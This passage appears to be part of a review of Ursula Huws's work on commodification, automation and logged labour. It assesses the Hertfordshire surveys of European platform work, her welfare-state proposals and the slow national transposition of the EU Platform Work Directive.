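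Commodification can also happen twice to the same purchase. In 2017 Ikea bought Taskrabbit, a website for hiring casual help, where furniture assembly is one of the most popular jobs. Ikea could then sell customers a flat-pack wardrobe to assemble themselves, and also the labour of somebody who would do it for them.

Huws concludes that technology alone cannot solve the problem of housework while companies develop it for profit, but some of her own evidence is more encouraging. She cites a time-use study by Altintas and Sullivan (2016), which found that the gap between women's and men's housework in the United States shrank by two-thirds between 1965 and 2010. About four-fifths of the change came from women doing less, which suggests that machines, ready meals and paid help did save them time. Huws argues that some of the saved time goes on consumption work and on the paid work needed to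 buy these things. That is plausible, but she gives no figure for how much. Even in Sweden, women still did about one and a half times as much housework as men, according to the figures she reports.

### Why Huws expects restructuring

The same theory explains why Huws doubts that automation will end work. A new machine destroys some jobs, but companies also use it to create new products, and until now they have needed people to make, sell and maintain those products. According to its publisher, *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism* sets out to debunk myths about AI by showing how new employment arises as old jobs disappear.

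In an article for the London School of Economics, Huws contrasted apocalyptic headlines about jobs with what was happening in the labour market. Monthly Review's *Ursula Huws on the Future of Work, via the LSE Business Review* quotes her view that "the universe is full of new opportunities for commodification". Her concern was whether the planet could sustain them.

Huws distrusts the way people promote new technology, but she does not oppose automation itself. In an interview held in 2024 and published in 2026, she told Ling that if any job ought to be automated out of existence, it was probably mining. She also said that supporters of new technology always seem to bring up medicine. They used to talk about kidney machines, and now the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, kept sending her emails about how AI would cure cancer or dementia.

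Huws argues that employers rarely adopt a new technology seriously until a financial crisis gives them a reason to. When profits fall, they need to cut costs, and they start with the best-organised workers, who are the most expensive and the most likely to resist. After the crisis of 1973, car plants brought in robots and printing firms brought in computers. After 2008, when credit was scarce, investors favoured companies such as Uber that could use other people's cars instead of buying their own.

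The pattern fits those cases better than it fits generative AI, which companies adopted quickly from late 2022 without a financial crash to prompt them. Illustrators, translators and customer-service staff were among the first workers it affected, and few of them had strong unions. A crisis may speed up automation but doesn't seem necessary for it.

Driverless taxis are a simpler test. The full title of *Driverless Uber cars are coming to disrupt the sharing economy* (Huws, 2016) includes the claim that "capitalism carries on as usual". Uber sold its own driverless-car unit in 2020, and by 2025 it was offering passengers in some American cities rides in cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. So the business has survived the loss of the driver, as Huws expected. Uber's success does not show whether the drivers find other work.

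### AI and the supply of new jobs

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of Huws's view. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index of occupations exposed to generative AI ranked clerical work as the most exposed. In high-income countries, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs were in the most exposed group, compared with 3.5 per cent of men's. Huws found much the same pattern in West Yorkshire around 1980, but the general job losses she forecast then did not happen.

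Young people may be faring worse. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The cause is still in dispute. Statistics Canada found in 2026 that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI is not the only cause.

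So far, the effects look more like restructuring than the end of work. But Huws's theory fits almost any outcome short of mass unemployment. It doesn't predict how many new jobs will appear, how soon, or whether the people who lost the old ones can do them, which are the questions that matter to an invoice clerk or a new graduate.

Huws argues that companies will keep finding new things to sell and will need workers to produce them. The second claim would fail if AI could do most new tasks as well as people and more cheaply. A company might then invent a new service and have AI design, sell and run it from the first day, so commodification would continue without creating many jobs. AI can already do much of the programming and customer support work that earlier waves of computing created.

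Some paid work would remain where customers want a human, the law requires one, or a low-paid worker is still cheaper than a robot. Consumption work might also shrink if software did the shopping and filled in the forms. But the cycle Huws describes also depends on people earning wages to buy the new products. If wages disappeared, companies would have to sell to the owners of capital, or to people living on public benefits or some other share of the income from AI.

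## Surveys of platform work and proposals for the welfare state

Huws expected most people to keep working for wages, but with less predictable hours and closer supervision. From 2016 she used surveys of platform work to study both changes. The surveys produced some of the first international estimates of how many Europeans did such work, though the estimates are probably too high.

### Logged labour

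In *Logged labour*, Huws (2016) argued that a new way of organising work had been spreading since the financial crisis of 2007–08. She called it "logged" in three senses. Employers or clients cut the work into standard tasks, as a lumber yard cuts up trees. They continuously monitor and log what the worker does. They expect the worker to be logged on, ready to answer a call for work at any time.

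Suppose a bar worker has a zero-hours contract, which guarantees no minimum hours. The pub uses an app to offer her a shift that evening and to record when she arrives and leaves. This is logged labour but not platform work, because the pub employs her and no platform finds her customers. Huws mentions a British pub chain with 21,000 zero-hours workers, and press reports of people who had to walk two miles for a one-hour shift. A gardener who finds a customer on a website and then agrees the price and hours in person does platform work, but his labour isn't logged, because nobody tracks or summons him. An Uber driver's job is both platform work and logged labour.

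Huws found similar methods in skilled private-sector jobs, public services, creative work, low-paid services and the informal economy. An engineer with a permanent contract may have to compete for a place on each new project, and an illustrator on the freelance site Upwork has to pitch for every job in a standard format. Cleaners who once found customers by word of mouth now have their hours and payments recorded. Their work has become more formal but no more secure, and they have less room to negotiate with the customer. Huws also saw a benefit for outsiders, since standard applications reduce the advantage of people with good contacts.

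The article shows each of the three features in many occupations, but not how many workers experience all three. For example, a surgeon whose hospital measures her output does not have to wait to be offered each operation. Huws called the trend a possible new "paradigm" of work, but her examples are too varied to establish that.

### What the surveys asked and found

The surveys measured platform work and some of the practices of logged labour. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank linked to Europe's social democratic parties, commissioned them with UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions. Huws designed them with the statistician Neil Spencer and other colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire. The first report, *Crowd Work in Europe* (2016), covered five countries. *Work in the European Gig Economy* (2017) added Italy and Switzerland, and *The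 Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2019) brought the total to thirteen. The later reports include the earlier results, so they don't independently confirm those results.

The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned about 2,000 people of working age in each country through online survey panels. In most countries it mixed the questions with those of other clients, so that people could not opt in because the subject interested them. It also balanced the samples by characteristics such as age, sex and region. The people surveyed in the first seven countries were a cross-section of adults, and most had never done platform work, although the University of Hertfordshire's *A fairer gig economy* describes them as 17,000 "online workers".

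The questionnaire avoided the term "platform work", which even researchers define differently. As Spencer, Syrdal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing bias in online surveys using alternative survey modes*, the questionnaire first asked how often people looked for work on sites like those it named, whether at home, outside the home or as drivers. It asked those who had looked how often they found paid jobs that way, and then how often they did particular kinds of work. The team counted only people who had both found and done such work.

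| Country and year | Ever (%) | At least yearly (%) | At least monthly (%) | At least weekly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2016 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Germany, 2016 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Italy, 2017 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| UK, 2019 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| France, 2019 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Czechia, 2019 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 33.9 | 28.5 |

The yearly figures, and the weekly ones for Germany, Italy and France, are calculated from the numbers of respondents in the 2019 report. Across all thirteen countries, the share of people who had ever done platform work ranged from 9.0 per cent in the Netherlands to 44.2 per cent in the Czech Republic. The team linked the high rates in southern and eastern Europe to low wages, though Austria and Switzerland did not fit the pattern. Age also accounts for some of the difference, because young people do more platform work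 and the Czech and Slovenian surveys stopped at 55, while the British and French ones went up to 75.

For most of these people, the work was a sideline. In every country, the largest group earned less than a tenth of their income from it, and no more than 12 per cent of platform workers lived on it entirely. More people called it their main income, and Huws reported in her 2016 article that around a third of British platform workers did so. She also reported that 11 per cent of British adults were platform workers, a figure the 2019 report lowered to 9.3 per cent for the same year.

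The share of British platform workers with no other income rose from 5.2 per cent in 2016 to 9.4 per cent in 2019. These percentages represent roughly 9 and 27 respondents, so the increase could be due to chance.

The team also interviewed 39 platform workers in Britain, Germany and Estonia. Of these, 37 had another job or other support, such as benefits, savings or a partner's wage. One full-time agency cleaner on the minimum wage took extra cleaning jobs through a platform. Several interviewees hid their platform work because they were ashamed of it or feared for their reputations.

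### Why the estimates are probably too high

Online panels can overcount platform workers because panel members already do small tasks online, often for small rewards, and may be more likely than other people to try other ways of earning money online. Weighting by age or region can't correct for this, since panel members may differ from other people of the same age and region.

Mistaken answers also inflate survey estimates of anything rare. Suppose that 60 people in a sample of 2,000 have done platform work, and that 2 per cent of the other 1,940 wrongly say they have. The survey will count about 99 platform workers instead of 60. The Hertfordshire questionnaire asked several questions in turn, which made a single slip less harmful but could not prevent people from clicking carelessly through all of them.

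Some of the results are hard to believe. In the Czech survey, 12.3 per cent of adults said they drove or delivered for platforms at least once a week. That share of the population the survey covered is about 670,000 people, in a country of fewer than eleven million.

The team tested its method by repeating the core questions offline. Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,794 people face to face in Britain in 2017, and 1,060 people of the relevant ages by telephone in Switzerland. The face-to-face survey found somewhat less platform work than the online one in Britain, and the telephone survey found much less than the online one in Switzerland. In Britain, the margins of error of the online and face-to-face estimates overlapped for weekly and monthly platform work, but the gap was wider for people who had ever done such work. In Switzerland, none of the margins overlapped.

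Spencer and colleagues had expected this order. They argued that people surveyed by telephone forget the list of possible answers, hurry to finish, and hesitate to tell an interviewer about low-status or undeclared work. They concluded that the results were consistent with unbiased online surveys, but the results are equally consistent with an online panel that contains too many platform workers. The team replied that a panel of heavy internet users should have inflated the figure for weekly platform work most, and that the biggest gap was instead in the figure for people who had ever done such work. However, panel members who try many ways of earning a little money might well do one job on a platform and never return.

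The gap in the British comparison is more worrying because the face-to-face interviews took place fourteen months after the online survey. If platform work was growing as quickly as the team's later figures suggest, the interviews should have found more of it.

Surveys based on random samples give lower figures than the Hertfordshire team's. In 2016, 7.9 per cent of the team's respondents said they did platform work at least yearly, while a British government survey in 2017 found that 4.4 per cent of people had done gig work in the past year. The European Trade Union Institute surveyed fourteen EU countries in 2021 and found that 4.3 per cent of adults had done platform work in the past year, and that 1.1 per cent were main platform workers, judged by their hours or income. Eurostat's pilot survey of seventeen countries in 2022 found that 3.0 per cent had done platform work in the past year.

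These surveys used different definitions, and those with interviewers may have missed people who did not want to admit to platform work. Even so, the Hertfordshire levels look too high, perhaps by a factor of two in Britain and by much more in Czechia. A 2017 survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to those levels, finding that about 10 per cent of adults had ever done platform work, but it also used online panels. The Trades Union Congress's announcement that Britain's gig workforce had doubled came from the Hertfordshire survey of 2,235 people, according to FEPS's *UK’s gig economy workforce has doubled since 2016*, so it is not separate evidence.

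The doubling in the share of adults doing platform work weekly, from 4.7 to 9.6 per cent, is more credible than either figure alone. The team used the same method both times, so much of the error should cancel out unless the makeup of the panel changed.

### Employees managed by app

The surveys also asked all respondents whether they used an app or website to learn when work was available or to record what they had done. In Britain the share who did so rose from 15.8 per cent in 2016 to 27.2 per cent in 2019. In eight of the thirteen countries, including Britain, France and Sweden, most of these people were not platform workers.

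This is the best evidence for Huws's claim that logged labour extends beyond platforms. It comes from the same panels, so the levels may again be too high. The question also covered very different experiences, from an accountant filling in an online timesheet to a bar worker waiting for a shift.

The interviews showed how customer ratings could add to the pressure. One British driver could see only his five-star ratings, so he was shocked when the platform removed him because his score had fallen. A cleaner said she always had to think about replying to customers within thirty minutes, or the platform would list her as unavailable. In France, Estonia and Slovenia, customers rated the work of more people outside platform work than in it.

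Huws and colleagues therefore concluded that platform workers were not a distinct group and that rules written only for them would not solve the problem. The law should cover the pub's app as well as Uber's if the two create similar difficulties.

### Proposals for income, rights and public platforms

Huws gave her fullest answer in *Reinventing the Welfare State*, which Pluto Press published during the pandemic in 2020. Benefit systems built after 1945 assume that a person either has a steady job or is looking for one. Someone whose hours change every week may earn too little to live on yet not qualify as available for work. Huws proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a means test, provided that its funding redistributes money from rich to poor.

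She also wanted a common set of rights for all workers, an idea she had already set out in a manifesto for the think tank Compass. The 2019 report recommended one clear definition of self-employment for employment law, tax and benefits. At present a courier can count as self-employed for one purpose and not for another. The report also called for higher or better enforced minimum wages, because most people took platform work to top up low pay from another job.

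Her most original proposal, which the 2019 report had already sketched, is for public bodies to run their own platforms. A council could use an app to arrange emergency babysitting, transport for disabled people or meals for someone who is ill at home. It could provide some services free and charge for others, train and vet the staff, and give them sick pay and holidays. The commission that now goes to a distant company would stay in the area, and residents would have a say in which services came first. The proposal follows from Huws's theory of commodification, since it would take care and housework partly out of the market.

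Demand would still be unpredictable under public ownership. If a parent can order a babysitter at an hour's notice, somebody has to be free to come. Either the council pays people to wait, which is expensive, or they wait unpaid, as they do now. A large service could reduce waiting by giving staff planned visits between urgent calls, but a small town might not have enough calls. The team itself warned that a public platform could undercut local businesses.

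Basic income has a similar cost problem. A payment large enough to let people refuse bad jobs would require much higher taxes, while a small one might help employers keep paying low wages. The minimum wage is therefore essential to Huws's plan. She also proposed the payment as an addition to public services, whereas some free-market supporters would use it to replace them.

### The dispute over employee status

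Unions and campaigners usually want platforms to treat their workers as employees, with a minimum wage, sick pay and protection from unfair dismissal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

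Huws later noted that some workers were unsure they wanted this remedy, including Brazilian platform workers whose mistrust she traced to their history. The European surveys suggest another reason for reluctance, since most people who did platform work every week already had a full-time job and might gain little from a second contract for a few hours.

Such a preference also depends on the choices available. Workers may refuse employee status because they expect fixed shifts and a manager, though the law in most countries doesn't require either. A part-time courier's preference for independence also doesn't justify leaving a full-time courier without sick pay. But the usual remedy, employee status, has limits, since the bar worker already has an employer and still doesn't know how many hours she will work next week.

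Huws proposes attaching more rights to work itself, whatever the contract, which would help people in both positions. The proposal is harder to apply to the minimum wage, because someone must decide whether a courier's waiting time counts as work. British law already has a middle category, "worker", which brings a minimum wage and paid holidays but not full employee rights. The Supreme Court placed Uber drivers in this category in 2021.

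### Influence on policy and the EU directive

Huws gave evidence to the European Parliament's employment committee and to the Taylor Review, the British government's inquiry into modern working practices. The University of Hertfordshire says that a European Parliament resolution calling for fair conditions and social protection for all workers cited a report to which her evidence had contributed, and that the research informed the work of European Commission departments. The university's own account shows that policymakers consulted the research, but not that they changed a law because of it.

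The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, does only part of what Huws recommended. It presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company can prove otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to dismiss a worker. These rules on automated management also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, which fits Huws's case for rights that do not depend on employment status. But the directive applies only to platforms, so it does not cover the pub's app.

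Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken existing protection.

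Germany had not published a draft by late September and planned no extension beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). France's labour minister had said the country would miss the deadline. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

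The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in putting a directive on whistleblowers into national law. Meanwhile, couriers in those countries have to rely on existing national and data protection law, because a directive does not by itself give them rights they can enforce against a private company.
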